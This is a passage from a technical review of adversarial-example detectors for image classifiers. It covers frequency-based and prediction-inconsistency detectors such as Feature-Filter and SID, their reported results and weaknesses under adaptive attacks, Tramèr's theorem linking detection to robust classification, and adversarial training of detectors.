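The argument for combining the two defences also has a gap. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that small pixel changes produce small coefficients, then conclude that an attacker who keeps the coefficients small can make only small pixel changes. This converse is false. For example, a pattern that brightens smoothly from 0.2 to 0.8 over 100 pixels has a Haar intensity of 0.006 at level 1 and 0.096 at level 3, where the threshold is 0.68, although its pixels differ by up to 60% of the full range. Adversarial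 training with a limit of 8/255 gives no assurance against changes of that size.

The conversion to greyscale creates a second weakness. A pattern made of two colours with the same greyscale value has detail coefficients of zero at every level, however vivid it looks, so ASD leaves it untouched. The penalty on coefficients might lead an optimiser towards such patterns, but the combined defence still scored 88.0% under that attack. Computing the intensities separately for each colour channel would fix this weakness, but it would also blur more of the brightly coloured clothing that people ordinarily wear.

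## Detectors that compare predictions before and after a transform

Some detectors run the classifier on an image and again on a transformed version, such as a slightly blurred one, and treat a difference between the two predictions as evidence of a perturbation. An attacker usually fits the perturbation to one classifier and one version of the image, so it may stop working when either changes. A slight blur should not change the prediction for an ordinary striped shirt, which a detector that measures wavelet coefficients can easily flag as an attack.

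*Feature Squeezing* (2017), an early version, calls this idea "prediction inconsistency". The method simplifies the image by reducing its colour depth or smoothing it, and flags the image if the classifier's outputs for the original and simplified images differ by more than a threshold. It needs no attacked images for training, which the paper counts as an advantage because a detector trained on attacked images tends to overfit to the attacks that produced them, as FAD did. But the approach works only if clean images keep their labels under the transform, as the second premise requires.

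### Comparing labels after a DCT filter

*Feature-Filter* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compares only the predicted labels. It applies a DCT to the whole image, keeps the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of the frequencies in each direction, sets the rest to zero and inverts the transform. If the classifier gives the filtered image a different label, the detector flags the original. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the filter keeps a quarter of the coefficients, which nominally cover the same frequency range as the LL subband of a one-level DWT.

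The reasoning is that people recognise objects from coarse features, while networks also use fine ones that people hardly notice. In a user study, 50 people labelled filtered versions of 30 ImageNet photographs and were right 96.5% of the time with $\alpha = 0.6$. Whether a classifier can do without the same detail is a separate question, and the answer was different for small and large images. Liu and colleagues tested the detector on C&W attacks against a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and against Inception-v3 for ImageNet:

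| Fraction kept, α | CIFAR-10: detection rate | CIFAR-10: false positives | ImageNet: detection rate | ImageNet: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97.0% | 1.2% | 72% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 98.2% | 3.0% | 84% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 98.2% | 5.8% | 98% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 98.2% | 10.8% | 100% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 96.2% | 34.0% | 100% | 10% |

On CIFAR-10, light filtering exposed nearly all the attacks, while heavy filtering changed the predicted labels of a third of the clean images. ImageNet photographs could be filtered much more heavily without changing their predicted labels, and detecting attacks on them required more filtering. The ImageNet figures come from only 50 attacked images and apparently as many clean ones, so even a measured false positive rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

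Detection didn't depend much on using a frequency filter. On CIFAR-10, the DCT filter reached an AUC of 0.962, while non-local means, a smoothing method that averages similar patches without a frequency transform, reached 0.958. Rotating the image, which doesn't remove any particular frequency band, reached 0.920. C&W perturbations seem to stop working after almost any disturbance, as they did in the purification experiments.

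C&W is therefore an easy test for this detector, and the study tests no other attack. PGD might be much harder to detect, because Niu and colleagues found that their classifier still failed after they deleted all three detail bands from a PGD perturbation. The detector would catch such an image if the filter changed one wrong label to another, but would miss it if the label stayed the same.

Random noise also causes disagreement. Liu and colleagues added noise too weak to change Inception-v3's label and then ran the detector. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it flagged 20% to 24% of the noisy images, depending on the type of noise, and none of the clean ones. They still describe the detector as tolerant of noise, citing error rates of 5% to 7% when they considered the classifier's five most likely labels. But they define the detector as comparing only the top label, so the higher rates are the relevant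 ones.

Disagreement between the two predictions can also indicate an ordinary classification error. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) reports that a classifier's incorrect predictions are less stable under image transformations than its correct ones, whether or not an attacker caused the error, and uses this difference to detect both kinds of error. A warning may be useful in either case, but it isn't enough to show that an attack occurred.

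A later detector, described in *A Novel Adversarial Example Detection Method Based on Frequency Domain Reconstruction* (2024), replaces the fixed cutoff with a trained filter. Its network takes a Fourier transform of the image, adjusts the real and imaginary parts with learned convolutions, and rebuilds the image. The detector then compares labels as before. Its best detection accuracy was 93.58%, against C&W. Some of the other test attacks made unusually large and visible changes, such as BIM, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 grey levels.

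### The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2021) train a second classifier for the transformed image instead of using the first one twice. Their Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) is based on the geometry of a classifier's decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where its label changes. Earlier work had found that this surface is flat in most directions around a clean image and sharply curved in a few, and that adversarial perturbations tend to point towards the curved parts. If a defender could change only those parts of the boundary, many adversarial images would get different labels while clean images would keep theirs.

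Training another network on the same pixels is unlikely to achieve this. Networks trained on the same representation of the data tend to learn similar boundaries, including the curved parts, which would explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Tian and colleagues therefore give the second network a different representation:

1. A one-level DWT splits the image $x$ into its four sub-bands, and SID adds them together with four weights:
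$$\tilde x = w_1 x_{LL} + w_2 x_{LH} + w_3 x_{HL} + w_4 x_{HH}.$$
The result has half the width and half the height of the original.
2. A second classifier learns to label these quarter-size images. It has the same architecture as the first apart from the input size, and its training also sets the four weights. The first classifier stays as it is.
3. SID runs both classifiers and subtracts their outputs class by class. If $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the two outputs for class $i$, the feature is the list of differences $f_i(x)-g_i(x)$ for all $K$ classes.
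4. A small network with two fully connected layers sorts this list into one of three classes: adversarial, clean with the same label from both classifiers, or clean with different labels. When SID is in use, the last two both count as clean.

If the first classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while the second gives "cat" 0.2 and "dog" 0.8, the feature is 0.7 for cat, −0.7 for dog and zero for every other class. Feature-filter would always flag such a disagreement, but SID can learn that some patterns of disagreement are harmless. Its training set includes clean images with random noise of the same strength as the attack. These form the detector's third class, which lets it accept noisy images that the two classifiers label differently. Unlike Feature-filter, SID needs attacked images for training.

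### Why the transform has to discard something

The weighted sum turns four numbers into one, so it discards information. In the earlier patch of sky, the Haar coefficients were 203 in LL, −1 in LH, −2 in HL and 0 in HH. With weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, their sum is 201.5. An attacker who adds 8 to HH and subtracts 4 from LL leaves the sum at 201.5, so the second classifier receives the same input. If that change misleads the first classifier, the two will disagree.

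Tian and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers and for images whose classes follow Gaussian distributions. They assume the two classifiers' outputs differ by at most a fixed amount on clean images. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the outputs differ by more than that amount on an attacked image. A second theorem does the same for quadratic classifiers.

For example, suppose two numbers, $u$ and $v$, describe an image, and $v$ is about a quarter of $u$ in every clean image. The first classifier computes $u+4v$. The second receives only $u$ and computes $2u$. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". A clean cat with $u=4$ and $v=1$ scores 8 on both. The attacker changes $v$ four times as much as $u$, in proportion to the first classifier's weights, and arrives at $u=3.5$ and $v=-1$. The first score drops to −0.5, but the second drops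 only to 7. The classifiers agreed on the clean image only because $v$ was a quarter of $u$, and the attack changed that ratio.

Now give the second classifier an invertible transform of the image, such as $u+v$ and $u-v$. It can recover the first classifier's score exactly, because $2.5(u+v)-1.5(u-v)=u+4v$. Training on the same images would lead to the same classifier in different notation, and the attack would fool both. In the theorem, the lower bound depends on the matrix

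$$\Sigma^{-1}-H^{T}(H\Sigma H^{T})^{-1}H,$$

where $H$ is the transform and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the images. When $H$ is invertible, the second term equals the first and the difference is zero. The lower bound is then zero too, so the theorem guarantees no disagreement at all. A complete DWT, with all its coefficients, would therefore be useless here. (A neural network trained on the complete DWT might still behave differently from one trained on pixels, because its convolutions would combine different values, but the theorem doesn't cover that.)

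The proof requires a transform that is linear and discards dimensions. It doesn't involve frequency, so $v$ could be a coarse feature or a fine one. With Haar filters and four equal weights, the weighted sum is a multiple of the upper-left pixel of each block, so the second classifier would get an ordinary image with three-quarters of its pixels missing. SID therefore doesn't depend on perturbations being high-frequency, and its detection results are not evidence for the first premise. It does need a form of the second premise, because the second classifier has to match the first on clean images after losing three-quarters of the dimensions.

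It is also unclear whether wavelets are a particularly good choice. The paper's experiments compare SID with other detectors, but not with a version of SID that discards dimensions in some other way. SID uses a symlet with 17 vanishing moments, whose filters have 34 weights. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so each filter is wider than the image and the coefficients carry little information about location.

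The theorem is also limited to attackers who ignore the second classifier, because the attack step depends only on the first classifier's weights. In the example, an attacker who knew about both classifiers could move to $u=-0.1$ and $v=0$, where both scores are negative. This takes a change of about 4.2 instead of 2.1, so the second classifier forces a larger change but doesn't prevent the attack.

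For neural networks, Tian and colleagues give measurements rather than a proof. They trained the second classifier for VGG on CIFAR-10 and tracked the squared difference between the two outputs. They report that it ended at no more than 5.95 for 500 clean images and at least 7.11 for the DeepFool versions. If so, a threshold between these values would separate the two groups perfectly. But SID's AUC for the same network and attack was 98.32%, so the separation can't have been perfect on all test images.

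### Detection results and transfer between attacks

Tian and colleagues compared SID with three other detectors. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features inside the network lie from those of clean images, allowing for the usual spread of each feature. Another uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how an image's features are arranged relative to their nearest neighbours. The third is *Feature Squeezing*. All clean images in the comparison were ones that the classifier had labelled correctly, which leaves out the ordinary mistakes most likely to cause false alarms. The table gives AUC in per cent for CIFAR-10:

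| Network and detector | DeepFool | FGSM | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SID | 97.08 | 94.79 | 99.38 | 96.56 |
| ResNet, Mahalanobis distance | 93.72 | 99.89 | 92.73 | 94.22 |
| ResNet, LID | 93.49 | 96.54 | 80.52 | 81.21 |
| ResNet, Feature Squeezing | 84.63 | 78.66 | 89.06 | 85.51 |
| VGG, SID | 98.32 | 84.92 | 96.55 | 95.61 |
| VGG, Mahalanobis distance | 93.84 | 99.76 | 89.13 | 78.84 |
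| VGG, LID | 90.02 | 96.85 | 80.04 | 73.68 |
| VGG, Feature Squeezing | 90.78 | 78.28 | 79.94 | 76.34 |

SID was the best detector for every attack except FGSM. On VGG it reached 84.92% against FGSM, compared with 99.76% for the Mahalanobis distance. The pattern was the same on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, possibly because FGSM takes a single large step that is less closely fitted to the first classifier and so misleads the second one too. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't rely on a second classifier, and a large step should make the features more abnormal.

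Even detectors with a high AUC can still miss a fair number of attacks. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow Gaussian distributions of equal width, an AUC of 97.08% corresponds to a detection rate of about 85% at a false positive rate of 5%, and an AUC of 84.92% corresponds to about 43%.

To test transfer, Tian and colleagues trained SID on one attack and tested it on the others. These are the AUC values for ResNet on CIFAR-10:

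| Trained on | DeepFool | FGSM | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 95.99 | 95.23 | 92.99 | 93.98 |
| FGSM | 92.66 | 93.64 | 90.31 | 93.27 |
| BIM | 94.26 | 95.27 | 99.68 | 99.31 |
| C&W | 96.02 | 96.37 | 95.54 | 97.58 |

SID never fell below 90%, and it beat the Mahalanobis and LID detectors in all 16 combinations. According to Tian and colleagues, this is because different attacks lead to the same curved regions of the boundary, so the two classifiers disagree in similar ways across attacks.

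The comparison with the other detectors is less convincing. When trained and tested on FGSM, the Mahalanobis detector has an AUC of 99.89% in the first experiment but 83.21% in this one, and LID drops from 96.54% to 76.54%. SID's AUC differs by only about one point. This case involves no transfer between attacks, so something else must have changed between the experiments, perhaps the size of the perturbations. The Mahalanobis detector also did slightly better on FGSM after training on DeepFool (85.42%) than after training on FGSM itself. Much of SID's lead in this experiment may therefore be unrelated to how well the detectors generalise.

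### SID against an attacker who knows it

Tian and colleagues also ran a white-box test on 1,000 images, in which the attacker knew both classifiers and the detector. The attack maximised a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's loss. They trained SID separately on large and small perturbations from two attacks:

| SID trained on (ResNet, CIFAR-10) | AUC, original attack | AUC, white-box attack |
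|---|---|---|
| BIM, large perturbations | 99.81% | 98.31% |
| BIM, small perturbations | 97.17% | 96.31% |
| FGSM, large perturbations | 96.13% | 93.47% |
| FGSM, small perturbations | 87.93% | 87.74% |

The largest drop was less than three points, and Tian and colleagues concluded that SID showed promising robustness. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) independently re-evaluated SID at a 5% false positive rate. Targeted attacks succeeded 93% of the time with a perturbation limit of 0.01 and every time with a limit of 0.031.

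When an attack fails in a defence's own tests, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak, and the detection rate alone doesn't show which. The defence's developers have little reason to keep improving the attack once it fails, because they already have a publishable result, whereas a real attacker would carry on. The detection rate they report is therefore best read as an upper limit on robustness, which a better attack could lower.

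The white-box table gives some reason to suspect that the attack was weak. A larger perturbation limit allows everything that a smaller one does, so an attacker should do at least as well under it. But the detectors' AUC was higher under the larger limits, at 98.31% against 96.31% for BIM and 93.47% against 87.74% for FGSM. This isn't proof, because the rows use differently trained detectors, but a successful search would be expected to produce the opposite. Raising the limit further would be a useful check. With no limit, an attacker can replace a cat with an ordinary photograph of a dog, which no detector should flag, so an attack that keeps failing as the limit rises is probably not working.

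There was also little reason to expect the second classifier to resist a direct attack. It is trained in the ordinary way, and giving a network a different view of the image doesn't make it robust, as Huang and colleagues found with their low-frequency network. To evade SID, an attacker must mislead two vulnerable networks in a consistent way, which is harder than misleading one but evidently still possible with a small perturbation.

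### Later detectors with a second opinion

Several later detectors keep the comparison but drop the wavelet transform. Mu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting adversarial examples via an orthogonal knowledge-distillation-based approach*, compare the protected model with a specially designed second model, with the aim of detecting attacks that were absent from training. Han, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, take their inspiration from SID but use a second model with a different architecture or a different kind of training. If the protected model chooses the label $y$, their most effective score is

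$$1-g_y(x),$$

where $g_y(x)$ is the second model's confidence in that label. If the protected model calls a picture an aeroplane and the second model gives "aeroplane" a confidence of 0.03, the score is 0.97.

Han and colleagues also show why the second model has to be different. They used PGD to make VGG19 label CIFAR-10 images as aeroplanes and passed these images to other models. A ResNet-34 with ordinary training gave the aeroplane label high confidence, because the attack transferred from one convolutional network to the other. An adversarially trained ResNet-34, a vision transformer and CLIP all gave it low confidence. The average AUC over seven standard attacks was 99.29% on CIFAR-10 and 98.31% on ImageNet for protected models with ordinary training, and 99.30% and 96.81% for adversarially trained ones. None of the seven attacks was designed to mislead both models at once, so these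 averages don't show whether the method avoids the weakness that defeated SID.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports nearly the opposite about architecture, with the best results coming from pairs of models with similar architectures. It checks whether models for different tasks give compatible outputs for the same image. Every pair reached an AUC above 85%, and most exceeded 95%. The difference in tasks may explain why similar architectures worked well. A perturbation that transfers between two models can lead both to the same wrong answer if they choose from the same labels, leaving no disagreement to detect. If their tasks differ, the perturbation damages both outputs, and the errors are unlikely to match.

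*Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) uses a wavelet comparison to detect AI-generated images rather than adversarial perturbations. It subtracts a fraction of an image's wavelet detail and measures how much a network's internal features change. If real and generated images respond differently, a perturbation detector calibrated on photographs could flag unattacked generated images as adversarial.

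*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) does without the second model and looks for inconsistency between the layers of a single network. It also reports results under an adaptive attack for the detector combined with adversarially trained classifiers. The combination succeeds on an attacked image if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it. One classifier labeled 55.88% of attacked images correctly by itself, and the combined rate was 83.08%. The detector flagged 73.03% of attacked images, so the combined rate would have been 88.10% if its misses had been unrelated to the classifier's errors. The actual rate was five points lower because the detector missed a larger share of the images that fooled the classifier, where detection matters, than of attacked images overall. The combined rate also has to be read with the false positive rate, because a detector that flags every image would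 score 100%.

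## Why frequency-based detection has limits

The fourth premise of the case for wavelet defences, that the attacker does not move the perturbation to other bands, is the only one that depends on what the attacker knows and wants. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, conjecture that perturbations differ from photographs in frequency because typical attacks do not control how the perturbation's energy is distributed across frequencies. The flat spectra that Yin and colleagues measured fit this explanation. If they are right, an attacker with a reason to control that distribution can remove the difference.

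### The argument from unwatched bands

Suppose a detector computes a score $T$ from some of an image's sub-bands. The score may be an energy, a ratio of energies or the output of a neural network. The argument against relying on it has four premises:

1. $T$ depends on the image only through its coefficients in the watched bands.
2. The transform is linear and invertible, so there are perturbations whose coefficients are zero in every watched band.
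3. Some of these perturbations are small and still change the classifier's label.
4. The attacker uses one of them, deliberately or by accident.

If a detector computes its score $T$ from only some wavelet bands, a perturbation $\delta$ confined to the other bands leaves the score unchanged, so $T(x+\delta)=T(x)$. Each attacked image then gets the same score as its clean original, so the detection rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is 0.5. A different wavelet, more training data or a better threshold cannot remove this limit as long as there are bands the detector does not use.

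The third premise is empirical and has good evidence. Anshumaan and colleagues misled classifiers on nearly all Tiny ImageNet images with perturbations aimed at coarse bands, although some of the energy leaked into other bands. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also misled classifiers on nearly all the images they tested by targeting coarse bands.

A linear model gives a rough idea of how much the restriction costs the attacker. If the classifier's output is a weighted sum with weights $w$, the largest change that a perturbation of L2 norm $r$ can produce within the unwatched bands is

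$$r\,\|w_U\|_2,$$

where $w_U$ is the part of $w$ that lies in those bands. Suppose the energy of $w$ is spread evenly over all coefficients. A detector that watches all the level-1 detail leaves a quarter of the coefficients free, so the attacker gets half the effect and needs twice the norm. One that watches three levels of detail leaves 1/64 of them, and the attacker needs eight times the norm. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool needed an average of 0.19% of the image's norm. Eight times that is 1.5%, still only a third of what FGSM used. The true cost may be lower for ImageNet classifiers, which respond mainly to low and middle frequencies.

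A detector that looks for fine detail can miss an attack even when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. *Latent Transfer Attack* produces mostly low-frequency perturbations because of the way it generates them, and ordinary PGD does so when the classifier is adversarially trained.

Real images cannot satisfy the second premise exactly, because pixel values are whole numbers and rounding the attacked image adds a little noise to every band. The variance of this noise is only about 1/12 of a squared grey level. In a photograph with an HH variance of 10, that is an increase of 0.8%, which is less than one standard error even if all clean images had the same variance. On a very smooth wall the increase would be about 8%, still tiny compared with the difference in HH variance between a wall and a lawn.

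A defender can also monitor every band. Because the transform is invertible, any perturbation must appear in at least one of them. However, the coarse bands contain most of the image, and clean images differ most there. The earlier smooth pattern, which shifts each pixel by 4 grey levels, had a relative energy of about 0.001 in LL. Suppose the LL energy of clean images varies by a factor of only 1.1 at one standard deviation, much less than in real photographs. The model used for HH then gives an AUC of 0.503.

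That calculation concerns energy, but a trained detector might recognise other features of a coarse perturbation. FAD, the neural detector of Yang and colleagues, still worked well without any level-1 detail. Such a detector covers every frequency band, but it is itself a neural network that an attacker can mislead, as FAD's developers found. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten proposed detectors and also concluded, more generally, that properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

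### Harmless changes to the detail bands

Ordinary image processing alters the frequency bands a detector monitors, even when no attacker is avoiding them. JPEG compression lowers the energy of fine detail, but it can leave visible steps between its 8 × 8 blocks. A Haar transform aligned with the blocks does not pick up these steps at levels 1 to 3, because none of the pixel squares it analyzes crosses a block boundary. If someone crops the image by one pixel, the steps fall inside the squares and appear as detail.

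Resizing moves detail from one level to another. Doubling an image's width and height by repeating pixels leaves no Haar detail at level 1, so a detector calibrated on such images would flag almost any ordinary photograph. Halving an image's width and height moves its level-2 detail to level 1. The mean squared coefficient at level 1 then stays the same if the spectrum is $1/f^2$, falls by about 30% if the spectral exponent is 1.5, and rises by about 40% if it is 2.5.

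Sensor noise is the hardest source of high-frequency energy to distinguish from an attack by energy alone. If a camera adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, the HH variance of a painted wall rises from 1 to 5, the same increase that a flat-spectrum perturbation of that size would cause. Switching to a noisier camera can therefore raise the HH variance of every clean image.

Experiments can hide the limits of frequency-based detection because their clean images have usually all been JPEG-compressed. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, note that virtually every image classification dataset consists of JPEG images. If an attacker perturbs the decompressed images and nobody compresses them again, a trained detector may learn to recognise disturbed compression traces. It would then flag a clean photograph that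 someone had merely edited.

*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* measured how much compression matters, though for a detector without wavelets. The detector cropped each image in three ways, recorded how the crops changed the outputs of eight deepfake classifiers, and passed the 24 changes to a trained decision rule. In the first test, its AUC was 0.981, and it flagged fewer than 0.5% of clean generated faces. On the test images of a 2026 competition, its false positive rate depended strongly on compression, which the team estimated from block artefacts:

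| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50–59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60–69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70–79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80–89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

The rate over all 6,002 images is about 27%. Compression also made real attacks harder to detect. For a different score, based on how much a median filter changed one classifier's output, compressing the inputs at quality 80 lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.79 on the team's own attacked images.

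Detectors that compare predictions are also sensitive to image processing. *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations* (2019) found that even JPEG compression at quality 100 changed some of the five most likely labels for normal images, though the effect was clearer for adversarial ones. Resizing, blurring and rotating had similar effects.

A change of dataset can be just as damaging. Wang and colleagues built a detector that breaks images down with Krawtchouk polynomials, a family of functions discussed further below. They trained and tested it on ImageNet and on three collections of face photographs, all attacked with universal perturbations, meaning that the same perturbation is added to every image. They report recall and precision, from which one can calculate the false positive rates:

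| Trained on | Tested on | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MEDS (faces) | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| MEDS | ImageNet | 95.0% | 35% |
| PubFig (faces) | ImageNet | 98.9% | 45% |
| Multi-PIE (faces) | ImageNet | 99.9% | 82% |

After training on Multi-PIE face images, the detector found nearly every attack on ImageNet but also flagged four in five clean images. Faces resemble one another much more than ImageNet photographs do, so the detector apparently flagged ordinary variation as perturbation. This supports the third premise for narrow collections of images, but also shows that a detector can fail badly outside the collection it was trained on.

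Defenders can add images with harmless changes to the training data and label them clean. When Wang and colleagues did this on ImageNet, the false positive rates implied by their figures were 17% with Gaussian noise and 9% with compression, compared with 12% for clean images alone. Retraining therefore kept the detector from failing on these changes, but the 12% rate was already high. Retraining also works only for changes that the defender anticipates.

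Sometimes a detector's score still separates attacks from harmless changes, and only the threshold is wrong. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector that tests batches of images instead of single ones. It separated PGD batches almost perfectly from clean batches of CIFAR-10.1, a newer dataset made to resemble CIFAR-10, but a threshold set on the original data could be too sensitive for the new images. The paper proposes choosing a threshold that flags, for example, only 1% of harmless batches from the new source, which requires the defender to have clean examples from that source first.

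Recalibration does not always help. The competition team also tried a detector that measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of known images. In a pilot with 100 images per category, it had an AUC of 1.000. After the team fitted the feature statistics to the full data, the detector caught none of their 1,002 attacked images, because the distances were now nearly seven times as large and the old decision rule no longer worked. The team attributes this to a broader distribution of features, although a broader distribution should by itself make such distances smaller. The team tried five fixes, none of which detected more than 4.4% of the attacks.

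### False alarms when attacks are rare

The meaning of an alarm depends on how common attacks are. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are adversarial, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

If 100 of a million input images are adversarial, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate catches 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 clean images, so only about one alarm in 527 is genuine.

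For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0095%, or about one clean image in 10,500. The defender would need to test nearly 32,000 clean images to be 95% confident that the rate was this low, even if the detector flagged none of them. The CIFAR-10 test set contains 10,000 images, and Yang and colleagues' main test of FAD used 410 clean images.

A 5% false positive rate can be reasonable if alarms are easy to handle. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, call it acceptable and suggest that extreme cases might justify 50%. An alarm from the detector above makes an attack about 19 times as likely as it was before the alarm, so it could trigger a slower second check. If the second check had the same error rates and made its errors independently, about one in 29 images flagged by both would be a real attack. Independence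 is doubtful, though, because a photo of a lawn or a heavily compressed image may set off both checks.

The share of inputs that are adversarial also changes over time, and a defender rarely knows what it currently is. During an attack campaign, one input in ten might be adversarial, and about two-thirds of the same detector's alarms would then be correct.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

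The argument about unwatched frequency bands does not apply to a detector that uses the whole image. Tramèr (2021) proves a more general limit in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. The theorem applies to any detector, with or without a frequency transform, and to any measure of perturbation size that is a metric, such as the L2 or L-infinity distance.

Consider a system that either labels an image or rejects it. Tramèr calls it robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting $x$ itself counts as an error, so a system cannot succeed by rejecting everything. The theorem turns such a system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$:

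1. Run the original system on the input $\hat x$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, look for any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that it does not reject, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

To see why this works, suppose that the system is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, and that an attacker has moved $x$ to $\hat x$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. The search in the second step cannot fail, because $x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

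$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon.$$

A robust system must therefore either reject $x'$ or label it correctly. It did not reject $x'$, so the label is correct. If the system labels $\hat x$ straight away, that label is correct for the same reason.

Tramèr compares the theorem to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because the result is not a valid message, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message. Similarly, the theorem shows that a defense that detects perturbations up to a given distance can be converted into one that corrects them up to half that distance.

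The resulting classifier is impractical because it has to search every image in a region with as many dimensions as there are pixel values, which is generally intractable for a neural network. But it needs no more training data than the original detector. Tramèr argues that researchers know of no way to make classifiers more robust by using more computation on each prediction, and that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. A claim to detect all attacks at $\varepsilon$ should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly under all attacks at $\varepsilon/2$.

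This makes it possible to check detectors against the better-tested literature on robust classification. Tramèr did so for 14 published detectors, adding the false positive rate, the missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors to get an upper limit on the total error. For 12 of the 14, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. They include the three detectors with which Tian and colleagues compared SID, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector:

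| Detector | Dataset and norm | ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet, L2 | 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Either these detectors are less robust than the figures suggest, or they contain an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification. Tramèr thinks the first is far more likely, since most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks and stronger attacks later broke many of them. Another detector was reported to work well on MNIST digits at an L2 distance of 8.9. No detector could be reliable at that distance, because it is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

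Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. A converse theorem shows that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be converted into a detector robust at $\varepsilon$, but the detector is impractical and less accurate on clean images. The option to reject inputs therefore lets a defence handle perturbations about twice as large.

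The theorem doesn't rule out good detectors, and it doesn't directly apply to detectors that claim to catch only particular attacks. Tramèr treats results against fixed attacks as estimates of worst-case performance, though some developers may not have intended them that way. An AUC alone is not enough for the calculation. The theorem also doesn't cover printed patches, because the number of adjacent pixels they cover is not a metric, so it cannot be used to test the results of Adversarial Spectrum Defense.

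### Hiding the watched coefficients

Some researchers respond to the fourth premise by hiding from the attacker which coefficients the detector uses. Wang and colleagues do this with Krawtchouk polynomials, which are less localised than wavelets but more localised than waves that span the whole image. One pair of parameters sets how often each function crosses zero, and therefore its frequency. Another pair shifts the crossings towards one side of the image. A random number generator controlled by a secret key selects the parameters. The detector combines the resulting coefficients into frequency bands, and a simple trained classifier then makes the decision.

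An attacker who doesn't know the key cannot calculate exactly which coefficients to leave unchanged. But the key has to leave enough useful coefficients for detection, so blocking more of them at random increases secrecy but reduces accuracy. Even without the key, an attacker knows that fine detail is the most informative part of the image for this kind of detector, and that a coarse perturbation is small compared with the image.

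It is unclear from the published experiments how much the secrecy helps. The detector exceeded 90% accuracy for 9 of 15 combinations of network and attack on ImageNet, but the main experiments include no attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it. Wang and colleagues describe the scheme as "not perfectly secure", since someone who can query the detector many times might learn its behaviour. They suggest blocking suspicious numbers of queries and changing the key periodically. They also concede that checking for noise-like artefacts fails against perturbations that do not resemble noise, such as recolouring an object.

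### Training the detector on attacks aimed at it

Lapid and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything. Their method, RADAR, applies adversarial training to the detector and leaves the classifier unchanged. The detectors are ordinary image networks that take every pixel as input. Before RADAR, their average AUC was 1.00 against PGD but between 0.00 and 0.13 against two adaptive attacks from Bryniarski and colleagues. An AUC near zero means that the detector rated almost every attacked image as *less* likely to be adversarial than the clean ones. After RADAR, the averages against the adaptive attacks were 0.98 to 0.99. At a 5% false positive rate, the attacks' average success rate fell from 84–99% to at most 2%.

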